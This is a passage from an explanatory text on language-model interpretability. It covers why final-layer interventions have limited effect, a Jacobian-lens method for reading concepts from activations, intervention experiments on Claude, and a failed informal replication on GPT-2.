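After the last layer, apart from a rescaling, only the comparison with each token's output vector $w_v$ remains. Adding $\alpha d$ to the final vector changes token $v$'s score by

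$$\alpha\, w_v \cdot d$$

Adding a direction to the final vector doesn't change the probabilities if it raises every token's score by the same amount. Suppose the output vector for "happy" is (1, 0, 2) and the one for "sad" is (0, 1, 2). Adding (0, 0, 1) to the final vector raises both scores by 2, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. The third number could still record perfectly whether the text is joyful, and a probe would read it easily. Adding the same direction several layers earlier might lead later blocks to favour "happy", but no blocks remain after the last layer.

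Late layers also have less opportunity to influence the rest of the text. Attention at later tokens reads vectors from earlier in the network, never the last layer's output. A change to that output can therefore affect later tokens only by changing which token is chosen next. This may be why steering the last third of Llama-2's layers had almost no effect on the ideology of its text in Kim's study.

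Interventions at the last layer can still change the output, depending on whether they affect directions that the remaining computation uses. Removing the 12-tag version of part of speech from BERT's last layer lowered word accuracy by 32 points, because the deleted directions included some that the output step used.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a method for finding such directions from the start. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds words that an activation tends to make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

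The logit lens treats an early vector as if it were already in the last layer's format. The J-lens first converts it. For layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change to the vector $h_\ell$ at one token changes the final vector there and at later tokens, and average this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

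Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the usual output step gives a ranked list of words. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply". The model only counted, but the lists included "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", none of which it was about to write.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists were noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. They then showed abstract concepts until the final few layers, where they switched to the next token. Part of this pattern comes from the method. At the last layer, there are no later layers for a vector to affect, so the J-lens becomes identical to the logit lens and has to show the next prediction. The early lists could also be noisy because an average linear effect is a poor summary of so many remaining layers, rather than because the early layers contain nothing abstract. Apart from some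 extensions, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

The researchers intervened on the model's activations to test whether it uses the concepts that the lens finds. In one type of intervention, they swapped the amounts of two concepts in an activation. For example, if it contained 4 units of one concept's direction and 1 unit of another's, they changed the amounts to 1 and 4 and left the rest of the vector unchanged. In another, they suppressed all the strongest concepts that the lens found. With those concepts suppressed, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally.

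In a further experiment, researchers trained a model to explain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing those concepts from the activations largely reversed the improvement. These results suggest that abstract content in the middle layers affects behaviour, but the lens selects content that can affect what the model writes, so it may miss abstract features that don't.

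An informal attempt to replicate the J-lens reading method on GPT-2 failed. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's own next token highly, at all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse at predicting the next five tokens of the text, a task closer to the J-lens's purpose. The test used fewer texts to fit the lens than Anthropic's 1,000 prompts, but increasing the number from 30 to 150 barely changed the result.

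This is a reason to doubt that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in every model. It is weaker evidence about where larger models hold abstract concepts, because the logit lens already works unusually well on GPT-2, and a concept can be available for the model to output without appearing in the next five tokens. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but one example isn't enough to establish how reliable the lens is. A stronger test would use larger open models, swap the concepts found at each depth, and check whether the answers change as the lens predicts.
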